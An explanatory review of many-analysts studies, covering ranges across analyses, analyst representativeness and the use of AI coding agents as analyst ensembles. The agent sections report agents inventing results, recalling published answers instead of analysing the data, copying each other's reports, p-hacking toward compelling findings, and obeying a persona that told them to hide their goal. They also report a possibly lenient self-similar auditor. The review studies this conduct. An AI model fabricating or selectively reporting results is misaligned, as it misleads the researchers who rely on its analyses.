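The strong claim that better methods would not remove the spread now looks doubtful. Giving analysts the same cleaned dataset reduced their disagreement substantially, so the disagreement in a typical many-analysts study is not the minimum. Nobody has found that minimum. Finding it would take a study that states the estimand precisely, supplies clean data, checks all the code and still lets the analysts make the remaining choices independently. Until someone runs such a study, researchers can say that a large part of the spread survives current remedies,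 but not that it would survive any remedy.

None of these studies directly tests whether some questions have no single answer. The economics study comes closest, because the typical estimate changed when the organizers changed who was being compared. Someone who asks only whether DACA increased full-time work hasn't said which comparison they mean, and cleaning the data better wouldn't settle that.

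## What a range over analyses can be expected to contain

The 29 soccer estimates support quite different ranges, depending on whether a reader wants the range to contain the average result across analysts, the effect that another analyst's approach would imply, or the real difference in how referees treat dark-skinned and light-skinned players. In a single-dataset meta-analysis, Bartoš and colleagues obtained an average odds ratio of 1.24 and a between-analyst heterogeneity τ of 0.13 on the log scale. The calculations for all three ranges can start from these two figures.

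### Three intervals from one set of estimates

The logarithm of 1.24 is 0.215. Each range in the table extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of that value, with the ends converted back to odds ratios.

| What the range is for | Standard deviation (log scale) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The average across analyses | 0.057 | 1.11 to 1.39 |
| Another analyst's approach, if the average were known exactly | 0.130 | 0.96 to 1.60 |
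| Another analyst's approach, with the average uncertain too | 0.142 | 0.94 to 1.64 |

The last standard deviation combines the other two, since $\sqrt{0.057^2 + 0.130^2} \approx 0.142$. Whether to include the uncertainty in the average depends on the data the new analyst will use. If the new analyst uses the same file as the 29 teams, the same chance variation in the matches affects all of their results, so most of that uncertainty cancels and 0.96 to 1.60 is about right. The wider range is for predicting what the new approach would find with an unlimited number of matches.

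These ranges are less exact than they look. Bartoš and colleagues' 95% interval for τ runs from 0.08 to 0.17. If τ is 0.08, the range for another approach is 1.06 to 1.45, which excludes an odds ratio of 1. If τ is 0.17, the range is 0.89 to 1.73. The standard error of 0.057 is also probably too small, because it depends heavily on one overconfident team. With a more realistic standard error of about 0.10, the widest range in the table becomes 0.90 to 1.72.

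A 95% range should miss one or two results out of 29. At least four of the published estimates (0.89, 1.71, 2.88 and 2.93) lie outside both of the wider ranges in the table. Some of these misses reflect a team's own sampling error, which the ranges leave out, and Team 27's estimate of 2.93 was so imprecise that it is only weak evidence against the ranges. But the calculation also assumes that differences between approaches follow a bell curve, while many-analysts results tend to have a tight center and long tails.

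### When any of these ranges covers the truth

None of the three ranges can be expected to contain the true value of the estimand unless a researcher assumes something about how the truth relates to the analyses. Advocates of pooling and advocates of reporting the spread make different assumptions about this.

The analysts' estimates may scatter around the truth, so that the average across all approaches would be right. The interval for the average is then also the interval for the truth, and τ matters only because it makes the average slightly harder to estimate. Alternatively, one approach may be right, but nobody knows which. The truth is then like one more draw from the distribution of approaches, and the appropriate range is 0.94 to 1.64. Without other information, the probability that dark-skinned players face higher odds of a red card is above 99.9% on the first assumption and about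 93% on the second.

Critics who attribute the spread to errors and differing questions have reason to doubt both assumptions. If τ comes mostly from mistakes, the truth is not a random draw from the results, and there is no reason to expect the mistakes to average to zero.

Both assumptions also fail if every analysis has the same bias. Suppose that an unrecorded variable, such as minutes on the pitch, raises all the estimates by 0.10 on the log scale. An average odds ratio of 1.24 would then correspond to a true odds ratio of 1.12. If we accept the standard error of 0.057, the 95% interval for the average would contain the true value only about 59% of the time.

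The wider range of 0.94 to 1.64 would still almost always cover the truth, but only because it happens to be wide enough, since its calculation doesn't measure the bias. If the analysts had agreed more closely, with a τ of 0.03, the same calculation would give a narrower range that covers the truth about 68% of the time. The range therefore gives the least protection when a shared mistake leads the analysts to agree.

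In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated study of inflammation and depression, the estimates from the small multiverse that treated fatigue correctly agreed closely but all fell below the true effect. The full set of specifications, most of them unjustified, gave a much wider range that did contain the true effect.

Readers can't detect a shared bias from the estimates alone, but the analysts may suspect one. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, point out that organizers who collect only effect sizes assume that every team endorses the data and the research design. In an earlier project on religiosity and well-being, some teams doubted that the survey questions measured the same thing in different groups of people, and others criticized the research question. Thirty-seven experts therefore helped develop an 18-item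 survey about the evidence and the suitability of the methods. Each team fills it in after finishing its analysis but before seeing anyone else's results. If most teams report that the data can't support a causal conclusion, a narrow range of estimates should not reassure readers. However, the survey doesn't measure how much wider the range should be.

### Why analysts are not a random sample

Bartoš and colleagues assume that the analyses are a "random, unbiased sample" of the plausible ones. They consider this easier to defend for many-analysts studies than for multiverses, because teams choose methods that are plausible and typical of their field.

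Being typical of a field is different from being typical of all defensible analyses, and neither guarantees the right answer. Write $\hat\mu$ for the pooled estimate, $\mu_A$ for the average over all analysts of the kind the organizers recruited, $\mu_D$ for the average over all defensible analyses, and $\theta$ for the truth. The total error is then

$$\hat\mu - \theta = (\hat\mu - \mu_A) + (\mu_A - \mu_D) + (\mu_D - \theta)$$

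The pooled standard error covers only $\hat\mu - \mu_A$, which comes from having one dataset and a limited number of analysts. The difference $\mu_A - \mu_D$ depends on who took part, and $\mu_D - \theta$ is the bias that remains even if every defensible analysis is included.

There are several reasons to expect a gap between $\mu_A$ and $\mu_D$ in the immigration study. Of the 158 researchers with recorded views, over half were sociologists and more than a quarter were political scientists, and each discipline teaches its own preferred methods. Every team also began by reproducing an earlier study that had found no effect. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Nate Breznau, one of the study's organizers, think this starting point may explain why the estimates cluster around zero. They also suggest that researchers have limited time and may stop looking once they find a result that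 makes an appealing story, in which case the analysis they report is not a random one.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tried to measure how unusual the human analyses were by comparing 897 estimates from 42 of the teams with 4,392 specifications that AI agents produced from the same survey. If the human results were random draws from the AI agents' distribution, 5% of them would fall in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

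Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but standard errors could also explain it. They compared estimates divided by their standard errors. An AI reviewer had checked the agents' analyses and could correct how they calculated standard errors, whereas they used the human results as reported. A team that ignored correlations among people in the same country would get an extreme value without any selective reporting. AI agents also may not sample defensible analyses evenly, so the comparison shows that the two groups differ but not which is closer to $\mu_D$.

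### Immigration researchers and their politics

Political views could also affect which analyses a study collects. Before the immigration teams analyzed anything, the organizers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) classifies 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and only 9 as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams estimated that immigration slightly increases support for social policies (0.014), while the moderate teams (−0.008) and anti-immigration teams (−0.019) estimated that it slightly reduces that support.

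The size of the gap depends on how one sorts the teams:

- The raw averages of Borjas and Breznau's two camps differ by 0.033.
- After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience, statistical skill and size, they get a gap of 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.
- Miao and colleagues report a gap of 0.028 among 42 teams with a stated stance. But they sorted the teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social policies, and labeled those who did "anti-immigration". Someone can expect that effect and still favor immigration.
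- *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) divides all 71 teams into thirds by their attitude to immigration policy. The most anti-immigration third averaged −0.013 and the neutral third −0.001, a gap of 0.012. With only nine clearly anti-immigration teams available, that third must include many moderates.

A gap of around 0.03 is only about 3% of a standard deviation in policy support, but it could still matter for a pooled estimate. If the three averages apply to a typical team in each group, the average over all 71 teams is almost exactly zero. It would be about −0.010 if the numbers of pro- and anti-immigration teams were reversed. Neither figure is a large effect, but the organizers would have changed the result by recruiting a different mix of teams, even with the same data and methods. Miao and colleagues found that AI agents with opposing personas reproduced 72% of the 0.028 gap.

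Borjas and Breznau trace most of the adjusted gap to five choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and whether to combine the survey questions into one scale. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates for each combination and found that the camps' different choices of combination accounted for 68% of the gap. Part of that figure is automatic, because when only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's result.

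It isn't clear that there is an ideological effect. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. The model gives each discipline category its own baseline. If a category contains a single team, its baseline fits that team exactly, so the team doesn't affect the estimated influence of ideology. This effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates, whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was not significant.

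According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes their comment at length, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. But Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, at a looser 10% significance threshold. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

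The criticism is persuasive on the main point. Borjas and Breznau themselves report that the large gap appears only after they control for discipline. They also report that, with nine anti-immigration teams, the study had little power to measure that group's influence. The raw gap is accurate for these teams, but it is weak evidence that researchers' politics drive their estimates in general. Politics also can't account for most of the spread, since ideology and all the control variables together explained only about 7% of the variance.

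The dispute over ideology does not settle whether analysts are representative, because discipline, training and a shared starting point could each move $\mu_A$ away from $\mu_D$ even if politics had no influence.

### Tests where someone knew the answer

The direct way to test whether ranges across analysts cover the truth is to give analysts data for which the organizers know the answer.

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, did this with an experiment on quick decisions. People judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. The experimenters varied how much the instructions stressed speed over accuracy to affect people's caution, how often each direction came up to affect their bias toward one answer, and how many of the dots moved together to affect how easily they could see the motion. *Vision for the blind* explains that 17 teams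 then received 14 datasets, each comparing two conditions, and had to infer which of these things the experimenters had changed.

This task tests whether analysts can identify a cause. It can't show how often a range of effect estimates covers the true size, because the task included no true effect size. The experimenters knew what instructions they had given, but scoring answers as right or wrong also assumes that those instructions had only their intended effects. If telling people to hurry also changes how well they see the motion, a team that reports both changes is correct but would be counted as wrong.

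Drug-safety researchers, including Madigan, Schuemie and their colleagues, use negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and a health problem that the drug is known not to cause. The true relative risk for each pair is 1, so an analyst can run the same method on many pairs and count how many 95% intervals contain 1. The results also give an estimate of the bias that a single dataset hides. Suppose that the log estimates for the controls average $b$ instead of zero, and that beyond sampling error they vary with a standard deviation of $s$. A corrected interval for a new estimate $y$ with standard error $\text{se}$ is

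$$(y - b) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{se}^2 + s^2}$$

If suitable controls for the soccer data gave a $b$ of 0.10 and an $s$ of 0.15, Team 23's interval would change from 1.10–1.56 to about 0.84–1.67. Such controls are hard to find because they must have the same biases as the real question. The first letter of a player's surname should have no effect on red cards, but it is probably also unrelated to minutes played, so it would not expose bias from that source. Negative controls also test only one method at a time, so to learn how often a range across analysts covers the truth, organizers would have to give the same controls to many independent teams.

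A more recent test used AI coding agents, which are language-model programs that write and run their own code. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a test chosen in advance. Since a significant result normally corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes zero, those intervals would have contained the true effect at most 46% of the time. An agent that ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

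The request for a compelling finding encouraged this kind of search, so the figures don't apply to analysts trying to answer one fixed question. But they indicate how badly intervals can fail when analysts choose what to report after seeing the results, as the human teams were also free to do.

We can sometimes put an upper limit on coverage without knowing the truth. About 25% of the immigration estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. If the true effect is zero or negative, the intervals for all the significantly positive estimates miss it. If it is positive, the intervals for all the significantly negative ones do. At least 17% of the intervals therefore missed the truth, provided that they all concerned the same quantity. Shared sampling error can't explain significant results in both directions, because it would push the estimates in the same direction.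 In the finance study, 24% of teams found a significant decline in market efficiency and 8.5% a significant increase, so by the same reasoning at least 8.5% of the intervals missed. These figures are for the teams' individual intervals, and a range that took account of τ would miss less often.

A proper test of such a range would need many datasets with planted effects and a set of independent analysts for each. The organizers could then check where the truth falls among the analysts' results. If it is usually near the middle, analysts scatter around it and pooling is justified. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it behaves like one more analyst's result, and the wider range is appropriate. If it often falls beyond all the results, the analysts share a bias. The test would take a lot of work because each dataset gives only one such ranking. With 50 datasets, a nominal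 95% range that really covered the truth 80% of the time would contain it in about 40, give or take 3, compared with 47 or 48 for a range with true 95% coverage.

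## AI agents as many-analysts teams

Human volunteers could hardly supply a set of independent analyses for each of 50 test datasets. The finance study alone took about 27 person-years, work that Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, value at roughly $2.7 million. They had 150 AI coding agents each analyze the same large financial dataset for $634, or about $4.20 per analysis. Converting the results to common units and recording the methods cost up to $1.60 more per analysis. At those prices, 30 analyses of each of 50 datasets would cost less than $9,000.

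### Building an ensemble

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, built analysis ensembles for three questions in five steps:

1. **Set the task.** Each agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis and a stated estimand. One task used the soccer data, and its estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Another used a randomized trial of programmers to ask whether AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer. The third used American election surveys to ask whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.
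2. **Run the agents separately.** Each agent cleans the data, chooses the controls and the model, and runs its own code. It submits the code and a report with an estimate, a 95% interval, a p-value and a verdict on the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues used four language models from 2025 and stopped each run after 250 messages or an hour.
3. **Audit each run.** Another language model reads the whole transcript, including the code and its output. It checks that the reported figures match what the code produced, scores the methods and passes or fails the run.
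4. **Extract the choices.** For each run, the organizers record the controls, exclusions, model and standard errors, using a list of categories drawn up for that dataset.
5. **Collect the estimates.** The organizers plot the passing estimates as a specification curve.

The second step works only if the agents are separate. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents with access to the same files found and copied each other's reports, so for the main experiment they gave each agent its own isolated workspace.

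A model's training data can also make its analyses less independent. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data, and others wrote confident reports with invented results. An auditor can catch both by reading the transcript, which contains no code that produced the reported numbers. It is much harder to detect an agent that runs real code but makes choices that lead to the answer it remembers. Recent or unpublished datasets are therefore safer, and the programmers' trial was new enough that the models had probably not seen its results.

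### What the audit removed

The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. Bertran and colleagues also gave each agent one of five personas, and the failure rate depended heavily on which one. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth told the agent to do this by any means necessary and not to mention the goal in its report. About 22% of runs failed under each of the first three personas, compared with 53% and 57% under the last two.

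The audit can also be wrong. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, and that model's runs failed the audit least often (18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others). It may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have been lenient toward work that resembled its own. Bertran and colleagues consider how to evaluate such auditors an open question. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent was wrong about which direction of effect would support the hypothesis. The auditor did not reliably detect these errors, so Bertran and colleagues corrected the verdicts with a simple program that compared signs.

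Even among runs that passed, some estimates for the election surveys were positive and others negative. This is weaker evidence of disagreement over methods than it seems, because the agents pooled different election years. An association averaged over different years is a different quantity, so the stated estimand did not fully specify what to estimate.

Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most skeptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programmers' trial. Removing the failed runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap was much smaller between the two personas that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false. The larger gap therefore came mainly from telling agents to search for support, as in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues.

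The mix of personas chosen for an ensemble determines how much support it will show. The share of supportive verdicts is 66 percentage points higher for the most confirmation-seeking persona than for the skeptical one, so moving a fifth of the runs from the skeptical persona to the confirmation-seeking one raises the overall share by about 13 points. A neutral prompt is the better default for a reference distribution.

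### Repeated runs of one prompt

Agents disagree even without personas. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six language models the same task in 480 runs. Each model had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, and regress departments' reappointment rates on their numbers of appointments. Cui and Alexander used two prompt styles and, where the model allowed it, four temperatures, which control how often a model picks less probable words. They ran each combination ten times.

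Runs with identical settings could give different slopes, even at a temperature of zero. The slopes fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace to differences in data preparation, such as how the code sorted tied records or treated missing department names. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few had t-statistics large enough to suggest one.

These models wrote their code in one attempt, without seeing any output. Some clusters may therefore come from mistakes that an agent would notice and fix, rather than from defensible analytic choices. Crashes also affected which estimates Cui and Alexander could collect. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when it received the whole task at once, but none when it received the task in stages, because it then always got a file path wrong.

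### One fork, two answers

Gao and Xiao gave all their agents the same neutral instructions. The agents analyzed about 7 billion trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 in a fund that tracks large US companies. One hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6, and each tested six hypotheses about market trends. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) also describes this experiment, as a pilot for new work, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

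The table shows the agents' first answers, in percent per year. The fourth column gives the interquartile range for each group of agents that made the same choice at the fork named in the last column. For price impact, that column leaves out an option that only six agents chose.

| Hypothesis | Median | Interquartile range | Range within each option | Leading fork (share of variance explained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
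| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Measure of efficiency (16%) |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithm or original scale (88%) |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | Weighting of trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithm or original scale (21%) |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Measure of impact (62%) |

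Trading volume is the clearest case. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose so much that fewer shares changed hands for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. The spread therefore comes almost entirely from an ambiguous question, in which "volume" could mean dollars or shares. This supports the critics who attribute such spreads to differing estimands.

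The other hypotheses do not all fit this pattern. No single fork explained more than about 17% of the variance for market efficiency or the realized spread. For volatility, agents that chose the same scale agreed almost exactly, yet the choice of scale explained only 21% of the variance. A few extreme estimates must account for most of the remaining variance.

The interquartile range can also mislead when estimates form two clusters. It spans the whole gap between them if the smaller cluster holds more than a quarter of the analyses, but almost none of the gap if it holds less. Half of the Sonnet agents measured volume in dollars, so their interquartile range would be close to 10.7. 80% of the Opus agents used dollars, so their interquartile range should be close to the small spread within the dollar group. Gao and Xiao later repeated the first stage with 35 agents running on OpenAI models.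 All but one measured volume in shares, and the range fell to 1.69.

Models differed just as consistently on other forks. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how strongly successive price changes are related, but no Opus agent did. More runs of one model therefore mostly give a more precise picture of that model's habits. Suppose that the average estimates of different models have variance $v_B$, and that repeated runs of one model have variance $v_W$. The average over $M$ models with $n$ runs each then has variance

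$$\frac{v_B}{M} + \frac{v_W}{Mn}$$

The choice between Sonnet and Opus explained 45% of the variance in the quoted spread. To illustrate, if the between-model variance $v_B$ is 0.45 and the within-model variance $v_W$ is 0.55, averaging two models with 50 runs each gives an estimate with a variance of 0.23. Increasing this to 500 runs each barely reduces the variance, but using ten models with ten runs each reduces it to 0.05 with the original total of 100 runs.

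### Feedback and imitation

After the first stage, each agent received two written reviews from other AI agents and revised its work. About 42% of agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of estimates moved toward the median and 36% away from it.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. For price impact, four of the five used the same measure. Of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, 58 switched to this measure, and the interquartile range of the estimates fell from 10.34 to 2.09. For volume, two of the reports used shares, two used dollars and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Estimates within each measure became nearly identical, but the overall range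 stayed at 10.69.

Gao and Xiao interpret this as imitation. The volume result supports that interpretation, since neither measure was a mistake and agents correcting errors would have had no reason to swap measures. Imitation did not always bring agreement. On market efficiency, the interquartile range more than doubled, from 2.43 to 5.68, as agents adopted the measure used in the top reports but calculated it in two different ways.

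The first-stage estimates are therefore the best reference distribution, as in the human finance study. They are also the cheapest, because the two rounds of revision raised the experiment's cost from $634 to $1,558.

### Recovering the forks from code

A list of categories drawn up in advance misses choices that nobody anticipated. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 choices from 207 of their soccer analyses into such a list, a third fit no category. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) instead identify the decision points from the analysis code.

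Their system uses a language model to pick out the lines of each script that carry an analytic decision. It then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option. The model assigns two options to the same fork if a competent analyst could not do both in one script. An analyst can fit a logistic regression and also cluster the standard errors, so those choices belong to separate forks. Dropping players without a skin-tone rating rules out filling in the missing ratings, so those are two options at one fork. People review the uncertain cases.

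Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 agent analyses of the soccer data and scripts from 19 of the human teams. They found 3,946 decisions, which reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. To find the important ones, they calculated the effective number of options at each fork,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of analyses that took option $j$. For example, the 90-to-60 split over dollar and share volume has $1/(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) \approx 1.9$ effective options, while the 34-to-1 split among the OpenAI agents has about 1.06. A fork counted as pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and it had more than 1.5 effective options. Seventeen forks qualified.

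In analyses held out from the fitting, those 17 forks predicted about 26% of the variation in the agents' verdicts but only 3% of the variation in the log odds ratio. The choice of standard errors contributed most to the verdicts, as expected, since it changes the interval without moving the estimate. In the soccer data, unlike the trading volume data, the main forks can therefore help explain why agents disagree about significance but explain little of the spread in their estimates.

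The agents' code is also a better record of their decisions than their written reports. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions from the reports, and 7% to 9% of all decisions appeared in the code but not in the reports.

### Listing the forks before running anything

Gao and Xiao's experiment spent much of its budget on agents that rediscovered the same few methods. They therefore propose agentic multiverse analysis, in which agents list the forks of a published study once and then run the resulting grid of specifications. Separate agents do each job:

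- The first agent reproduces the published result from the original data, and the process stops if it fails.
- The second lists every option it could carry out with those data, including options it suspects are wrong. It produced between 138 and 266 options per paper.
- The third grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the criteria of Simonsohn and colleagues. It then selects a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications and chooses the significance test, all before any estimate exists.
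- The fourth writes one script that runs the whole grid, and a fifth checks the script against the list and the data.

In the final check, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones across ten papers. In one case, the script labeled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and the resulting p-values would have looked plausible.

The ten papers came from one management journal. The agents rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, and the grids produced 1,755 estimates. The total cost was $553, or between $28 and $96 per paper. In the table, a significant result has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05 under the chosen test. Papers D and F each have two figures because each contains two claims.

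| Paper | Specifications | With the published sign | Also significant | Main weakness or sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Level at which standard errors are clustered |
| D | 192 | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | Second outcome known only for selected cases |
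| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparison with cases already treated |
| F | 170 | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and few clusters |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Choice of significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Control for trends that differed beforehand |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Apparent effect before the treatment |

The direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. Paper A's effect was positive in all 216 specifications, though typically about half the published size. Paper E's result held up worst. The paper studied a treatment that reached groups at different times, and its published effect came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already been treated. Without those comparisons, 78% of the estimates had the opposite sign.

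The share of significant specifications is not the probability that a claim is true. Paper J's share of 47% is the third-highest in that column, behind the main claims of Papers D and F, so the share alone would have made the paper look fairly robust. But 90 of its 91 significant specifications also showed an effect before the treatment happened.

The results also depend on which model does the listing and grading. When an OpenAI model repeated the process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On three of the other four, the two models chose different significance tests, which for Paper H raised the share of significant specifications from 0% to 38%. On Paper I, the second model never proposed the control for earlier trends, and the share rose from 10% to 46%. An omission like this is more serious for a range of estimates, because it removes estimates from the range,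 whereas a different test changes only the p-values.

Gao and Xiao chose three of the papers while building the system and two for their subject matter, and drew only five at random. The table therefore shows what the method can find, but it does not estimate how often published results are fragile.

### Sampling runs or enumerating forks

Repeated runs and grids both produce a weighted distribution over specifications. If specification $s$ gives the estimate $\hat\theta_s$ and has weight $w_s$, the share of the distribution at or below a value $y$ is

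$$F(y) = \sum_s w_s\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\theta_s \le y\}$$

where the last factor is 1 if the estimate is no larger than $y$ and 0 otherwise. With repeated runs, $w_s$ is the share of runs that followed that path. With a grid, every specification has the same weight. For trading volume, the Opus agents' choices give an average of about +4.0% a year, while equal weights give about +0.7%.

The weights from repeated runs estimate how often another run of the same kind would make each choice, as in a human ensemble. Equal weights don't estimate this, and a researcher can change them just by splitting one option into two.

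However, repeated runs are a poor way to find rare options. An option that an agent picks with probability $q$ appears at least once in $K$ runs with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. With 150 runs, that is 78% for an option with a probability of 1% and 14% for one with a probability of 0.1%. Some methods that human analysts commonly use never appeared among the 150 agents. An agent that lists options directly can include rare ones with little extra work, although the gap in Paper I shows that one model's list is not enough.

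A grid also has to leave most forks out. Seventeen forks with two options each would give 131,072 specifications, so Gao and Xiao's system varies only the four to eight forks it ranks as most important and fixes the rest. Independent runs vary all the forks at once. They also contain independent coding errors, which widen the spread but make it possible to notice that something is wrong. An error in a grid's single script can shift hundreds of estimates together without widening the spread.

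Organizers could combine the two methods. They could run a few dozen agents on several models, recover the forks from the agents' code, and add any options that other models propose. Reviewers who had not seen the estimates would then remove the invalid options. The organizers could run every combination of the remaining options and weight each specification by how often the independent runs made those choices, with a small minimum weight for valid options that no run used. None of these studies has tested this approach, and setting the minimum weight would require judgment. If a fork changes the estimand, as the choice between dollars and shares does, each estimand still needs its own distribution.

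## Whether AI agents' spread can stand in for human analysts' spread

An ensemble of AI agents costs only a few dollars per analysis, but it can replace a many-analysts study only if the agents disagree about the same things as people do, and by as much. The only direct test is to give agents and people the same data and the same question. Gao and Xiao write that their agents "disagree much as the human teams do", but no human team had analyzed their data, so they could compare the agents only with people who had worked on other questions.

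### The finance task, repeated with agents

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, used AI agents to repeat the finance study of 164 human teams. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the task 158 times. The trading data are confidential, so the model received only the human teams' instructions, a description of the data and a few sample rows. It wrote code, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the code crashed or left out a result, the model received the error message and could try again, up to eight times.

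The table compares the agents' answers with the human teams' first answers, before any feedback. Each cell gives the agents' figure first, then the humans'. Medians are in percent per year and widths are in percentage points. The published percentiles set limits on the shares in the last column but don't give their exact values.

| Hypothesis | Median | Width of middle half | Width of middle 80% | Human estimates inside the agents' middle 80% |
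|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | 7.5 / 27.3 | 25–65% |
| Realized spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | 25.7 / 28.4 | 65–90% |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 3.7 | At most 15% |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 16.2 / 27.1 | 65–90% |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | 120.2 / 2.5 | 50–75% |
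| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | 11.5 / 248.5 | 25–65% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents' estimates are generally less dispersed than human analysts' estimates, but this is mainly true of the tails. The middle 80% of the agents' estimates covered a narrower range on five of the six hypotheses, but the middle half was clearly narrower on only three. If agents could stand in for people, the range covered by the middle 80% of their estimates would contain about 80% of the human estimates. For clients' share of volume, that range contains at most 15% of them.

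Market orders are the exception, with a middle 80% nearly 50 times as wide among agents as among people. When Huang and colleagues matched each run to the nearest path through a fixed list of forks and recalculated its result, the width of the agents' middle half fell from 4.1 to zero, so the listed forks did not cause the spread. A likelier cause is that the field identifying market orders is blank before November 2009. An agent that treated those blanks as "not a market order" would find an enormous increase. An agent ensemble can be too wide because of coding errors, as well as too narrow because of shared habits.

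To stand in for human analysts' spread, the agents' spread should also be widest on the hypotheses where people disagree most. Across the six hypotheses, the rank correlation between the agents' widths and the human widths is 0.66 for the middle half and −0.14 for the middle 80%. Six hypotheses are too few to establish whether the two vary together, but these results give little reason to be confident that they do.

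### Habits that models share

The agents' estimates were close together because most runs made the same choices. The next table shows some of these choices for market efficiency. Huang and colleagues also ran three older OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) and reported all four models together, so the last column is the combined total minus the GPT-5.2 runs.

| Choice | Human teams (164) | GPT-5.2 (158 runs) | Older models (462 runs) |
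|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend to the measure | 36% | 100% | 62% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% | 37% |
| Sample the data daily | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop the open and close of trading | 24% | 0% | Under 1% |

All four models almost never sampled daily or cleaned the data in these ways. They differed in their choice of trend model, which contributed most to the gap between the agent and human medians in Huang and colleagues' recalculation. The human teams used about 2.1 effective options for the trend model and the older models used 1.9, while GPT-5.2 used exactly one. All four models also come from one company, and Gao and Xiao found sharp differences between agents running on two Claude models, which come from another.

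The experiment's design may have contributed to some of these habits. The agents saw only error messages, so they couldn't notice a strange value in their results and add a rule for outliers, as human teams could. They were also instructed to compute each measure month by month, which may have steered them away from daily sampling. Letting the agents inspect their output would show how much of the uniformity comes from the model.

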